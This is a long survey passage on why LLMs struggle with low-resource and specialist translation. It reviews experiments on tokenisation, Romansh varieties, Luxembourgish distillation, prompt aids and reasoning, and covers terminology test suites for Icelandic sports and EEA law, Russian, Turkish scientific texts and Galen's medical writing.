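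Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages still have no test set of this kind, including creoles outside the two large collections. A team that wants to enter one of these creoles at WMT has to produce its own test first. A test for a language can also leave out some of its varieties. The Indic task uses Sohra, the written standard form of Khasi, so its scores don't measure how well systems translate the Pnar or War varieties, which differ considerably from Sohra.

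Open test sets help small research groups, but they also spread across the web, where LLM developers collect training data. WMT (2026) released the references for the 2025 Indic test and invited teams to use them in their experiments, so high scores on that test from newer models may partly reflect memorised answers. The Sorbian organisers avoid this problem by having teams hand over their models, which the organisers then run on questions they never release. This is practical for a model with 2 billion parameters, but companies such as OpenAI and Google don't hand over their largest models.

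## Experiments on why low-resource translation fails and what helps

Rankings compare whole systems, which differ in size, training text and prompts. To find out why a translation fails, researchers have to keep most of these fixed and change one. There are four common explanations for failure in small languages, and more than one can apply to the same language. A model may have seen too little of the language. Its tokeniser, the component that cuts text into word-pieces, may cut the language into fragments too small to be useful. The model may start writing in a larger related language. Or it may understand the language but be unable to write it.

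### Little text and poor tokenisation

*Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) tested 15 models on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 examples for each. The models included general LLMs with 3 to 671 billion parameters, an LLM tuned for translation, two versions of NLLB, and Google Translate. Twelve pairs included English, and the other ten, such as Arabic to Hebrew and Chinese to French, did not. COMET scores were lower on average and varied more for the pairs without English. Most LLMs also did worse on pairs with a less-resourced language, such as English to Tamil and Khmer to English.

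The comparison between pairs with and without English is imperfect because the texts differed as well as the languages. The English pairs came from a 2020 WMT task, and the others came from TED talks, Swiss government texts and a Chinese–Korean collection. COMET scores for different target languages also aren't on exactly the same scale.

Developers rarely publish how much of each language a model has seen, so Qian and Scherrer estimated it with a measure they call the token activation rate (TAR):

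TAR = different tokens used in a sample of the language / tokens in the model's vocabulary

The Arabic side of 3,000 sentence pairs used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in Qwen3 4B's vocabulary, a TAR of 1.63%. Developers usually build a vocabulary from character sequences that are frequent in a large text collection, so a language with plenty of text gets many whole words and long pieces, while a language with little text gets a few short pieces that recur constantly. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had the lowest TARs in nearly every model. NLLB divides its vocabulary more evenly among languages.

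Language pairs with a higher TAR tended to get better COMET scores. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.72 for every model except DeepSeek-V3.2 in chat mode, where it was 0.32. Many models also scored lower when the grammars of the two languages differed more. This may be why Chinese to French did worse than French to Italian, although all three languages have plenty of text.

These results can't separate the effect of scarce text from that of poor tokenisation, because the tokeniser reflects how much text there was in each language. In two models whose developers published the mix of languages, the rank correlation between TAR and a language's share of the training data was 0.77 (Bloomz) and 0.67 (EuroLLM). Yet languages with very different shares can have similar TARs. Gujarati made up 0.07% of Bloomz's training text and Arabic 4.65%, but their TARs were 2.3% and 2.6%. Testing tokenisation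 alone would require training the same model on the same text with two different tokenisers. Qian and Scherrer did not do this, and they describe their findings as correlations, not causes.

A model's size also matters. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are Small Language Models the Silver Bullet to Low-Resource Languages Machine Translation?*, tested small LLMs on translation into English from the 200 languages of FLORES, with an LLM judge scoring the results. Scores fell far more for small models than for larger ones when the source changed from a large language to a small relative, such as from German to Luxembourgish. Many African, Austronesian and Indigenous American languages scored lowest, while Luxembourgish and Maltese did moderately better. Song and colleagues suggest that these two have more data or benefit from their larger relatives, which fits the strong Bhojpuri scores at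 WMT.

### Understanding a language without being able to write it

Romansh, a language of the Swiss Alps with 40,000 to 60,000 speakers, is a good test of the other two explanations because it has six written forms. Five are regional standards with their own spelling and literature, and speakers of one often can't understand another. The sixth, Rumantsch Grischun, is a constructed form that the authorities use for official texts, and most Romansh text on the web is in it. Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate German texts into each form. They compared each output with human translations in all six forms. The table gives BLEU scores for the regional forms.

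| Form requested | Share of Romansh speakers | Match with the requested form | Best match with another form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sursilvan | 50% | 29.5 | 25.2 (Rumantsch Grischun) |
| Vallader | 20% | 27.0 | 20.5 (Puter) |
| Puter | 12% | 23.1 | 23.3 (Vallader) |
| Surmiran | 10% | 17.8 | 19.6 (Rumantsch Grischun) |
| Sutsilvan | 3% | 10.0 | 27.2 (Rumantsch Grischun) |

When the researchers asked for Sutsilvan, they mostly got something closer to Rumantsch Grischun. The high score against the Rumantsch Grischun reference shows that much of the output was reasonable Romansh in the wrong variety, as with Egyptian Arabic at WMT. A low score against the Sutsilvan reference alone could not have distinguished this from bad Sutsilvan. Some newer Gemini versions mix up the varieties less but still strongly favour the larger ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 17.3 in Sutsilvan and 45.3 in Rumantsch Grischun.

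Gemini 2.5 Flash could read Sutsilvan well, so its trouble was mainly in writing it. When it translated Sutsilvan texts into German, it scored 89.8 on a learned metric, compared with 93.1 for Sursilvan texts.

Vamvas and colleagues offer three explanations for this gap but call them speculative. Knowledge of related languages may help a reader more than a writer: someone who knows Italian can guess at a Romansh text but not compose one. When a language has several written standards, a writer also faces more choices than a reader. And if the tokeniser cuts words into many small pieces, the model makes more choices per sentence, and an early mistake affects later ones. The researchers think the variety of standards matters most for Romansh, and the table supports this. A language with a single standard, such as Icelandic, would need a different explanation.

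### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a small model, called the student, on the output of a stronger one, called the teacher. Song and colleagues used it to teach Luxembourgish to two small LLMs. They relied on the fact that LLMs translate out of Luxembourgish much better than into it:

1. They collected 621,033 Luxembourgish sentences, mostly from news articles and dictionary examples, with no English translations.
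2. The teacher translated each sentence into English. For *Wéi vill Sprooche schwätzt Dir?* it would produce "How many languages do you speak?"
3. In one version of the experiment, they also checked the translations against a dictionary, which confirms that *Sprooche* means "languages".
4. They trained the students on the resulting pairs. A student learning to write Luxembourgish gets the English question as input and has to produce the Luxembourgish original.

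The teacher's mistakes are therefore in the English, and the Luxembourgish that the student is trained to produce was written by people. Human checkers rated 92% of a sample of the GPT translations fully correct.

The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the teacher and no dictionary check. The scores are spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts word-pieces instead of whole words.

| Model | Into Luxembourgish, news | Into Luxembourgish, FLORES | Into English, news | Into English, FLORES |
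|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before | 5.8 | 4.6 | 27.1 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, after | 44.6 | 23.5 | 65.4 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 6.5 | 4.8 | 26.3 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after | 42.0 | 22.8 | 59.9 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.4 | 22.6 | 54.1 | 34.0 |
| NLLB 3.3B | 20.0 | 31.1 | 40.5 | 48.5 |

The news scores overstate how well the models translate, because the news test resembles the training data and its English side was also machine-made, though people checked it. On FLORES, the fairer test, the gains are still large, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma slightly outscored a Llama model 35 times its size when translating into Luxembourgish. But NLLB, with 3.3 billion parameters, did better than both in each direction.

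The experiment is also direct evidence that the amount of training text matters. Using all the training pairs instead of a quarter of them nearly doubled the spBLEU scores for translation into Luxembourgish, with the same model and the same kind of text. The training method mattered too. The students scored only about 13 on the news test and 9 on FLORES when trained with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

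Student models can inherit their teacher's faults. NLLB's translations sometimes ended abruptly, and so did those of the models trained on them. Gemma's average on SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, fell from 0.67 to 0.62 after training to write Luxembourgish and to 0.59 after training to translate into English, although Song and colleagues write that the training did not make the students forget their other abilities.

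#### Which side should be synthetic

An alternative is to have an LLM translate plentiful German or English text into the small language. Vamvas and colleagues compared the two directions for Romansh by training the same NLLB model on similar amounts of text, translated by Gemini 2.5 Flash in both cases. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from German into each form of Romansh.

| Training data | Rumantsch Grischun | Sursilvan | Vallader | Puter | Surmiran | Sutsilvan |
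|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 35.9 | 29.4 | 26.0 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 29.2 |
| Plus German texts put into Romansh by the LLM | 41.4 | 30.4 | 29.4 | 24.6 | 18.5 | 12.1 |
| Plus Romansh texts put into German by the LLM | 48.1 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, for comparison | 45.3 | 37.1 | 36.1 | 34.7 | 27.1 | 17.3 |

Training on Romansh written by the LLM improved results for Rumantsch Grischun and the two largest regional forms, but worsened them for the other three. The Sutsilvan score fell by more than half, even though the researchers had used a classifier to relabel each synthetic text with the form it seemed to be in. Training on real Romansh text paired with synthetic German improved results for all six forms, and the resulting model beat Gemini 3 Pro in each.

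The researchers changed little besides the synthetic data, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation. It shows that an LLM's tendency to drift towards larger varieties can pass to any system that trains on its output. An encoder-decoder network with 1.3 billion parameters can also keep six close varieties apart if its training examples do, so small model size alone doesn't explain the confusion.

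Seventeen raters assessed the translations, and the researchers report that their model is the first to write fluently in the individual forms. Raters agreed fairly well on fluency, with a correlation of 0.68, but only weakly on the accuracy of whole documents, at 0.32. The general LLMs still scored higher on translation into German, where Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 94.4 on the learned metric and the best fine-tuned NLLB averaged 92.5.

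#### Where distillation may not work

The Romansh project had 140 million tokens of Romansh text, plus 23 million tokens of human translations and dictionary entries, far more than many small languages have. The teacher must also be able to read the language. Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with 10,000 sentences of Khasi, one of the north-eastern Indian languages from the WMT competition. An LLM judge scored the student's translations into English from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.30 with GPT-4o-mini as the teacher, but only to 0.10 with Llama 3.3 70B. For Assamese, distillation raised the score for translation into Assamese from 0.37 to 0.65, but did not improve translation into English, which already scored 0.64.

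Further training can also fail to help. Signoroni and Rychly (2026) tested small LLMs on six languages of Italy, including Ligurian, Friulan and Sardinian, using datasets such as FLORES+ and the small OLDI-Seed. Additional pretraining and fine-tuning of a small LLM brought no improvement over just asking it to translate. A team that entered the 2026 WMT task for Ligurian and Ladin seems to have had similar problems, since its paper's title, as listed by Machine Translate, refers to "Learning the Limits of LLM Adaptation".

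### Dictionaries, grammars and example sentences

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and put information about the language into the prompt. A dictionary should help when the model lacks a word. In the Romansh experiments, Vamvas and colleagues gave Gemini a dictionary entry for every word of the source text. The entry for the Sursilvan word *stos* gave the base form *stuer*, the German translation *müssen* ("must") and the grammatical form, second person singular present tense.

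The dictionary raised Gemini's score for translation into German from 91.0 to 91.4. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on these slightly better translations, its average score for writing Romansh was 42.6 BLEU instead of 42.5, which is no real difference. This is unsurprising, because Gemini already read Romansh well. A dictionary may help more when the model hardly knows the language or has to write it, but the experiment tested neither case.

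Song and colleagues' dictionary check raised spBLEU on FLORES by only 0.6 points for Llama's translations into Luxembourgish, but it raised the LLM judge's score from 0.70 to 0.83. Fixing a few important words could explain the difference, since one wrong noun can ruin a sentence but barely changes its overlap with the reference translation, which spBLEU measures. However, the judge, Gemma 3 27B, had given 0.51 to the untrained Gemma 2 for Luxembourgish output with an spBLEU of 4.6, so it may be too lenient to show how much the check helped.

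Examples of translated sentences can help mainly by showing the model which language to write. Without any, Gemini 2.5 Flash often translated Romansh into English when the prompt asked for German, and its BLEU score was 3.2 instead of 51.2. A few examples fixed this. The learned metric fell only from 91.0 to 85.2 when the output was in the wrong language, a weakness also found at WMT.

#### Whether a grammar book helps

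Many endangered languages have a grammar book but almost no translated text, so an LLM that could learn from the book would be useful. In early experiments, adding a grammar book to the prompt improved translation. These books also contain many example sentences with translations. According to Song and colleagues, Seth Aycock and others found that nearly all of what the models learned came from these sentences, not from the explanations. *Rashid* (2026) attributes the gains largely to the examples and to word meanings that the books supply, so its tests use a hand-written description of the grammar instead of a book.

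Invented languages allow a stricter test, since no model can have seen them in training. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) describes experiments in which models were given explanations of grammar rules and had to apply them in languages constructed from Latin or French. The models learned from the explanations, but less so as the rules became more complex. Fine-tuning on worked examples of the reasoning helped considerably, though the improvement did not carry over well to unfamiliar or more complex features. LLMs can therefore use a grammar rule to some extent, but a real language requires applying dozens of rules at once.

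#### Choosing the right examples

If translation quality depends mostly on the example sentences in the prompt, it matters which ones are chosen. *Compensating for Data with Reasoning* (2025) compares ways of choosing them for two varieties of Ladin, Val Badia and Gherdëina. It tests prompts with no examples, prompts with random examples, and a method called Fragment-Shot, which splits the input into fragments and looks up translated sentences that contain them. For a sentence about a bus that leaves at eight, Fragment-Shot might find one sentence with "the bus leaves" and another with "at eight". An extended version of the method uses a second Ladin variety as an intermediate step when there are no direct translations.

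The five models tested, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, made good use of the limited examples when translating out of Ladin. The choice of examples mattered much more for translation into Ladin, where Fragment-Shot worked best but the quality remained limited. Romansh, a related language, showed the same gap between translating out of the language and into it.

Retrieval can fail because the search misses the relevant entry or because the model misuses the entry it receives. In *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation*, Court and Elsner tested translation from Southern Quechua into Spanish with retrieved word-part translations, grammar lessons and example sentences. In their subtitle, they attribute the shortcomings to both retrieval and understanding. Yang et al. (2026) combined similar examples and linguistic explanations with LLM agents that criticise and revise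 each draft. They report that such aids can improve translation in several small languages, including some in which one long word can express a whole English sentence.

The WMT 2026 programme lists more work of this kind. One paper compares vocabulary and grammar information for Upper Sorbian. Another describes a system for Ainu, an Indigenous language of Japan, that gives a general LLM word lists and help from a dedicated translation model.

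### An LLM in front of a rule-based translator

With all these aids, the LLM still has to write the low-resource language, which is the part it does worst. In LLM-assisted rule-based translation, the LLM handles only English, and an ordinary program produces the translation using a dictionary and hand-written grammar rules. The method needs no translated sentences, but someone has to know the language well enough to write the rules.

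Here is an example with an invented language that puts the verb last, adds *-ka* to the object and marks the past tense with *-ti*. The English sentence is "Yesterday the old fisherman sold me a trout."

1. The LLM reduces the sentence to a pattern that the program can handle: subject "fisherman", verb "sell", tense past, object "trout".
2. The program looks up the words. It finds *tamo* for "fisherman" and *seri* for "sell", but has no entry for "trout".
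3. It applies the rules and leaves the missing word in English: *tamo [trout]-ka seri-ti*.
4. The LLM turns the simplified pattern back into English, "The fisherman sold a trout", so that the user can see what the translation contains.

The program can't switch to a larger language or make up words, and a missing word is easy to spot. But the translation has lost "yesterday", "old" and "me". The LLM could put some of this into extra sentences, such as "The fisherman is old", if the rules cover them, but anything outside the patterns is lost. An evaluation therefore has to compare the output with the original sentence, because a comparison with the simplified one would not count these omissions as errors. The method suits phrasebooks and language lessons better than news articles.

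### Reasoning before translating

Reasoning modes like the one Gemini 2.5 Pro used at WMT have brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but the results in translation are less encouraging. Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, tested four models with reasoning on and off, translating from English into nine languages. These are average XCOMET scores:

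| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Command A Reasoning | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 79.9 |

Reasoning lowered the score in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and language. The exception was Claude in Persian. Most of the losses were small, but DeepSeek-R1 lost between 6 and 9 points in Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

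The researchers found that the models' reasoning mostly consisted of splitting the text into segments and translating each in turn. The models seldom went back to revise a segment or try an alternative. The researchers therefore trained Command A Reasoning on 28,000 examples that each contained a rough draft, corrections to the meaning, corrections to the style, and a final version, in that order. The average score rose from 77.3 to 82.0. The same training with only the final translations raised it to 81.5, so most of the improvement came from having good translations to imitate, and the structured reasoning added only half a point.

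All of these scores come from one automatic metric, and the researchers chose the training examples with another learned metric that may make the same errors. None of the nine languages is as low-resource as Romansh or Khasi, except possibly Persian and Hindi in some models' training data. The models date from 2025, and later ones may reason differently.

There is less evidence for small languages. In the Romansh tests by Vamvas and colleagues, turning on Gemini's reasoning added half a BLEU point when it translated into Romansh. Qian and Scherrer found that models generate more reasoning when the target language has a low TAR. With Qwen3 4B, the amount of reasoning for a language had a correlation of 0.79 with the gain over a version of the model without reasoning. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the gain, since the languages with the weakest translations also had the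 most room to improve. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the correlation was −0.98, so more reasoning went with worse results.

A model can also use extra computation to produce several complete translations instead of one long chain of reasoning. Wu and colleagues' 2026 WMT entry repeatedly refines candidate translations and chooses among them. When they tested the selection step on the 2025 data, having LLMs compare candidates in pairs worked clearly better than scoring each one separately. For a small language, though, the method depends on judges that can recognise the language, and the smaller LLM judges failed to recognise Egyptian Arabic.

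## Legal, medical, sporting and other specialist vocabulary

A language can have plenty of text overall but very little in a particular field. *Up to Par?* (Sigurðsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) notes that Icelandic media cover several sports heavily, yet only one of the more than 70 glossaries in Iceland's terminology bank covers a sport, climbing. By contrast, official translators have been putting European law into Icelandic for decades, so there is far more of it than one would expect in such a small language. A system's general score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it translates a match report or a regulation.

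### How a fluent translation gets its terms wrong

Many technical terms are ordinary words with a second meaning. In basketball, "the paint" is the marked area in front of the basket. Icelandic calls this area *teigur* or *vítateigur*, while the word for wall paint is *málning*. A system that picks the everyday sense will translate "She scored ten points in the paint" as *Hún skoraði tíu stig í málningunni*, which is grammatical but means that she scored in wall paint. The correct translation ends with *í teignum*.

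The right word can also depend on the sport. A penalty in football can be *vítaspyrna*, but that word contains *spyrna*, "kick", so it makes no sense in golf. *Refsing* works in golf but not in football, and *víti* works in both. Reports often don't name the sport in every sentence, so a system may have to infer the sport from the surrounding text.

In law, even a good synonym can be wrong, because many terms have a fixed official equivalent. A lawyer who finds an unfamiliar word in place of the official term may reasonably assume that it refers to something else. The European Economic Area extends the European Union's single market to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, so Iceland needs Icelandic versions of a large part of EU law. According to *Translation Centre*, from Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, the ministry's translators have done this work since 1990 and specialise in texts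 that require standardised vocabulary.

For the same reason, a legal translation has to use the same word for the same thing throughout. One way to measure this is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is:

consistency = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is the share of a term's occurrences that received a particular translation. If a regulation mentions "undertakings" ten times and the system uses one Icelandic word eight times and another twice, the consistency is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Using a single word throughout gives 1 even if the word is wrong, so correctness also needs to be tested.

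### Sports and European law in Icelandic

Two of the 2025 test suites measured how well systems translate terms from English into Icelandic. Sigurðsson and colleagues collected 300 segments on football, basketball, chess, golf and gymnastics, mostly from real news reports and other coverage. They marked 722 occurrences of terms and listed acceptable Icelandic translations for each. The suite later became known as SportsEval.

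Hauksdóttir and Steingrímsson (2025) present the other suite in *Automated Evaluation for Terminology Translation Related to the EEA Agreement*. They took sentences from 32 EU regulations and two directives whose Icelandic versions appeared in 2024 and 2025, and looked up the standard translation of each term on the official website for the agreement. A formatting mistake split some of the sentences before the systems received them, which left 256 sentences with 408 terms from science, technology, economics and society.

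Both suites tested 34 systems and scored them the same way. A program checked whether the output contained one of the listed translations in any grammatical form, since Icelandic nouns change their endings with case and number. People then checked a sample and were not limited to the listed translations. For the legal terms, one former translator at the ministry's centre checked 50 sentences per system. The sports sample had 37 segments with 77 terms.

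The table shows the percentage of terms that each system translated correctly, next to its human score in the general task.

| System | General task | Legal terms, automatic | Legal terms, by hand | Sports terms, automatic | Sports terms, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 46.5 | 72.0 | 54.6 | 76.6 |
| Erlendur | 68.3 | 53.3 | 76.3 | 47.9 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.0 | 34.9 | 57.0 | 47.0 | 71.4 |
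| Claude 4 | 47.8 | 38.5 | 60.2 | 37.0 | 55.8 |
| UvA-MT | 30.6 | 13.1 | 25.8 | incomplete | incomplete |
| NLLB | 24.1 | 26.6 | 43.0 | 30.8 | 29.9 |
| ONLINE-G | – | 55.9 | 79.6 | 37.0 | 61.0 |

The automatic scores are much lower than the manual ones, mainly because the lists leave out translations that people accept. For example, the sports list has only *sniðskot* for "layup", but a large Icelandic text collection contains 219 words beginning with "layup", so many Icelanders use the English word. The translator who checked the legal sample accepted 117 translations that were not on the list. The automatic scores are therefore useful for comparing systems but underestimate how many terms are right.

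The automatic and manual methods rank the systems similarly. The main difference in sports is that Shy-hunyuan-MT overtook Gemini for first place in the manual check, by a single term. A follow-up paper, *Scoring the Translation* (Steingrímsson and Sigurdsson, 2026), revised the automatic method for sports and found that the new results agreed with a manual evaluation of six systems.

Even on the manual scores, the best systems got more than one term in five wrong. At that rate, a page of a regulation with 20 such terms would contain about four mistakes, and a translator would have to check all 20 terms to find them. ONLINE-G, the top system for legal terms, translated every tested term correctly in 64% of the sentences.

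#### General rank and term accuracy

The ranking of systems in sports is largely the same as the general ranking, with Gemini, Erlendur, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 in the same order in both. We would expect this if sports terms are just a difficult part of ordinary Icelandic, and models trained on more Icelandic translate more of them correctly.

In the legal results, by contrast, ONLINE-G, one of the anonymous online services, came first on both the automatic and the manual score, although it was only 24th of 33 systems in the preliminary general ranking. Claude 4 did slightly better than GPT-4.1, which had been 20 points ahead of it in the general task.

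Hauksdóttir and Steingrímsson suspect that ONLINE-G is an encoder-decoder system with EEA documents in its training data. Such documents make up a large part of a widely used collection of English–Icelandic sentence pairs. ONLINE-G only tied for ninth place in the sports suite, which supports their suspicion, because a system that was simply good at terms should have done well in both suites.

If ONLINE-G was trained on these sentences, its score overstates how well it would translate next year's regulations. If it was trained only on older regulations, its advantage is real, because legal vocabulary recurs from one act to the next. Nobody outside the company can check which is true, but NLLB's results provide some evidence. The 2022 model predates the Icelandic versions of these acts, so it can't have memorised them. Judges rated its general Icelandic below UvA-MT's, yet it got 43% of the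 legal terms right and UvA-MT got 26%. In sports, NLLB was only three points better in the manual check than Gemma 3 12B, UvA-MT's base model. NLLB had probably learned much of the legal vocabulary from earlier legal translations.

The percentages in the manual check correspond to 93 terms. ONLINE-G beat Erlendur by only three terms, so a different choice of 50 sentences might have reversed their order. The 21-term gap between ONLINE-G and GPT-4.1 is much harder to attribute to chance.

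#### Right once and wrong the next time

The sports suite contains 142 terms that occur at least twice. Gemini translated 108 of these correctly at least once, but only 56 of those 108 (52%) correctly every time. Claude 4 had the same rate, with 42 out of 81, and no other system reached 50%. Sigurðsson and colleagues conclude that a system may get a term right by accident.

The true rates are probably higher, because if a system writes the listed word in one sentence and an acceptable synonym in the next, the program counts the synonym as an error. Such variation may even be good style in a match report. In a contract, the same result would matter only if someone showed that the other translations were wrong or misleading, and the legal suite did not test consistency.

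#### Output that stopped early

Some of the sports scores have little to do with how well systems translated terms. The test suite consisted of five documents, one per sport, and only 15 of the 34 systems returned the 300 segments in their original form. DeepSeek-V3's output for football and basketball was incomplete because the documents were too long for it. UvA-MT stopped after about 15 sentences in each document, and other systems repeated earlier sentences in a loop. Two EuroLLM models wrote Swedish instead of Icelandic.

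The researchers repaired what they could and marked the affected systems in their tables, but the scores still combine two different problems. DeepSeek-V3 got 9% of the basketball terms right and 23% of the chess terms, a higher chess score than Claude 4's. Its overall score was 18%, but a user who pasted in one paragraph at a time would probably see better results.

### Tests in Hindi and Russian

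WMT also lists a 2025 suite for legal translation from English into Hindi, by Singh, Kumar and Ekbal of the Indian Institute of Technology Patna. It has 5,000 sentences, far more than the Icelandic suites. That year's general task had no human evaluation of Hindi, so the suite's results cannot be compared with an official human ranking.

The English-to-Russian test suite of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) does allow a comparison, though specialist terms are only a small part of it. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses 465 test items, mostly single sentences, covering 55 kinds of difficulty such as idioms, word order and verb aspect. Its standard is that of a university course for professional translators, so a grammatical translation can fail if it follows the English too closely. Hand-written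 rules decided the clear cases, and three linguists each judged a different part of the remaining 45% or so, discussing borderline cases together.

Systems can mistranslate a specialist term even in an otherwise ordinary sentence. In one of their examples, someone persuaded Kennedy and another senator to "sponsor the legislation", meaning to introduce it. Many systems used the Russian word *sponsor*, which normally means someone who pays for something, so a Russian reader would think the senators had financed the bill.

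The table shows the share of items each system passed, its rank in the suite, and its rank in WMT's human evaluation. Tied systems share a rank.

| System | Items passed | Rank in the suite | Human rank, general task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenyiil | 93.1% | 1 | 3 |
| Algharb | 93.1% | 1 | 5 |
| Yandex | 93.1% | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 89.7% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 5 | 3 |
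| Claude 4 | 89.5% | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.2% | 5 | 6 |
| UvA-MT | 83.7% | 10 | 10 |

Yandex, the Russian search company's entry, gained most. Manakhimova and colleagues conclude that specialised translation systems still have an edge over general LLMs on fine-grained difficulties, but the evidence for this is fairly thin. The gap between 93.1% and 89.5% is about 17 items, and Gemini, a general model, is in the top group. Wenyiil and Algharb also have identical scores in every category, which suggests their output was nearly the same, so they shouldn't count as two independent successes.

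Only two of the 465 items test a term from a specialist field, too few to rank the systems on terminology. Most systems passed one of them, and Yandex passed both. Ten items test ambiguous words, and eight of the ten systems chose the right meaning in all of them, making ambiguity the easiest category in the suite. So these systems can usually pick the right sense of a word when both senses are common and the target language has plenty of text. An error like the Icelandic *málning* for the basketball "paint" may come more from not knowing the Icelandic term than from misreading the English, though the suites differ too much to settle this.

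Legal terms can also vary within one language. A driving licence is a *Führerschein* in Germany and a *Führerausweis* in Switzerland, and a Swiss authority will expect the Swiss word. For 2026, Machine Translate lists a test suite by a team from the research centre Eurac on legal terminology in different varieties of German.

### What a glossary changes

Professional translators usually take terms from a glossary, often one the client supplies, rather than from memory. An LLM can use such a glossary to fill gaps in its vocabulary and to choose the client's preferred term when several are correct.

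WMT has a separate task for specialist vocabulary. WMT (2025) announced two tracks for that year. In the first, systems translate passages of one or more sentences, each with a small dictionary of only the terms that occur in it. In the second, they translate whole financial documents between English and Traditional Chinese, with one dictionary for the whole collection. The second is closer to real work, because a company's glossary exists independently of the text and most of its entries are irrelevant to any given page.

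Teams had to run each system three times. For a software manual with the sentence "Open the consumption model containing the measures and attributes you want to include", the German versions of the test look like this:

| Run | What the system receives |
|---|---|
| No terminology | the English text only |
| Proper terminology | "consumption model" = *Verbrauchsmodell* |
| Random terminology | "include" = *aufnehmen*, "want" = *möchten* |

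The random run is a control, needed because any dictionary entry taken from the reference translation gives away part of the answer. If a system improves as much with *möchten* as with *Verbrauchsmodell*, the test shows only that hints help. The value of the terminology is the improvement beyond what random words produce.

The WMT organisers planned to measure general quality, consistency, and term success, which is the share of terms for which the output contains the dictionary's translation. A system could raise its term success by inserting the required words into broken sentences, so they planned to count a system among the best only if no other system beat it on both quality and term success.

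The organisers subtitled their findings "Terminology is Useful Especially for Good MTs". This makes sense, because a correct noun is of limited use in a sentence that is otherwise wrong, and a system has to inflect the noun and fit other words around it. Erlendur came third in the first track and won the second. It can search a custom glossary for entries relevant to a text and use them in the translation, which is useful when the glossary covers a whole collection.

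#### Finding the terms

The findings of the 2026 task are subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". An invented example shows why finding them can be hard. In basketball, a screen is a legal way of blocking an opponent's path, and one Icelandic term for it is *hindrun*. Suppose the glossary has this entry and the text reads "After the centre's screen, the replay appeared on the big screen." A simple search finds the word twice, but the entry applies only to the first use. The search may also miss "screened" and "screening", which the translator would want to treat consistently with the noun.

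Terms can also be part of longer phrases. Sigurðsson and colleagues had to decide how to treat "star point guard", because their list contains only "point guard" but Icelandic may join all three words into one. They were also unsure whether everyday words such as "win" and "shin" counted as sports terms. If specialists disagree about what a term is, a program can't be expected to find exactly the right set.

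Once someone has picked the right term, an LLM is well suited to the rest of the job, which is writing a grammatical sentence that contains it. This is probably why so many 2026 submissions add separate steps before or after translation. Machine Translate's programme lists one that selects terms, translates and then revises, and another that uses a repair loop. It also lists a proposed metric that judges terms in context instead of counting matches, which could avoid penalising correct words that are missing from a term list.

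Icelandic sports had no glossary until the Árni Magnússon Institute published the terms from the sports suite, with one file for each sport. Developers can now give these lists to their systems. That would help readers of Icelandic sports news, but later scores on the same suite would then measure how well systems look up terms.

#### Scientific texts in Turkish

*Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), describes a competition that tested finding and using terms in English-to-Turkish scientific texts, first separately and then together. In the first subtask, systems found the technical terms in a text and matched them with their translations. In the second, they corrected the translation of terms using hints from experts. In the third, they received a translation and a glossary and had to find and fix the terms without hints.

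In the combined subtask, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2, the strongest system the organisers ran for comparison. OpenAI has since released better models, and more work on the prompts might have improved GPT-5.2's results. Still, the result shows that a small model, which a university or publisher could run on its own hardware, can compete on a narrow task it has been trained for.

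FAU also reports that the models remained far behind human experts at following expert terminology, which fits poorly with the idea that using terms is the easy part. But the two tasks covered different languages and texts, and Turkish may be harder in this respect because it adds long chains of endings to nouns, while a glossary lists only the basic form.

### Rare words in an ancient medical text

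A system may translate a specialist text badly because the words are rare or because the text is new to it. These causes are easy to confuse because obscure texts tend to contain rare words. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) could compare the two using the works of Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, because some of his books exist in several English translations and others in none.

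The test used ten passages from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work with two recent English translations, and ten from a book with no English translation, which gives recipes for plasters and other drugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated all 20 passages, producing 60 translations. At least two specialists marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model had written it, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

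They used a version of MQM adapted to technical content, which ignores style:

score = 100 − 100 · (minor errors + 5 · major errors + 25 · critical errors) / number of words

A translation needed 87 points to pass. In a 300-word text, one critical error lowers the score by about 8 points, so a translation could pass with a serious mistake, such as the wrong mineral in a recipe. The researchers therefore also applied a stricter rule, under which a single critical error means failure.

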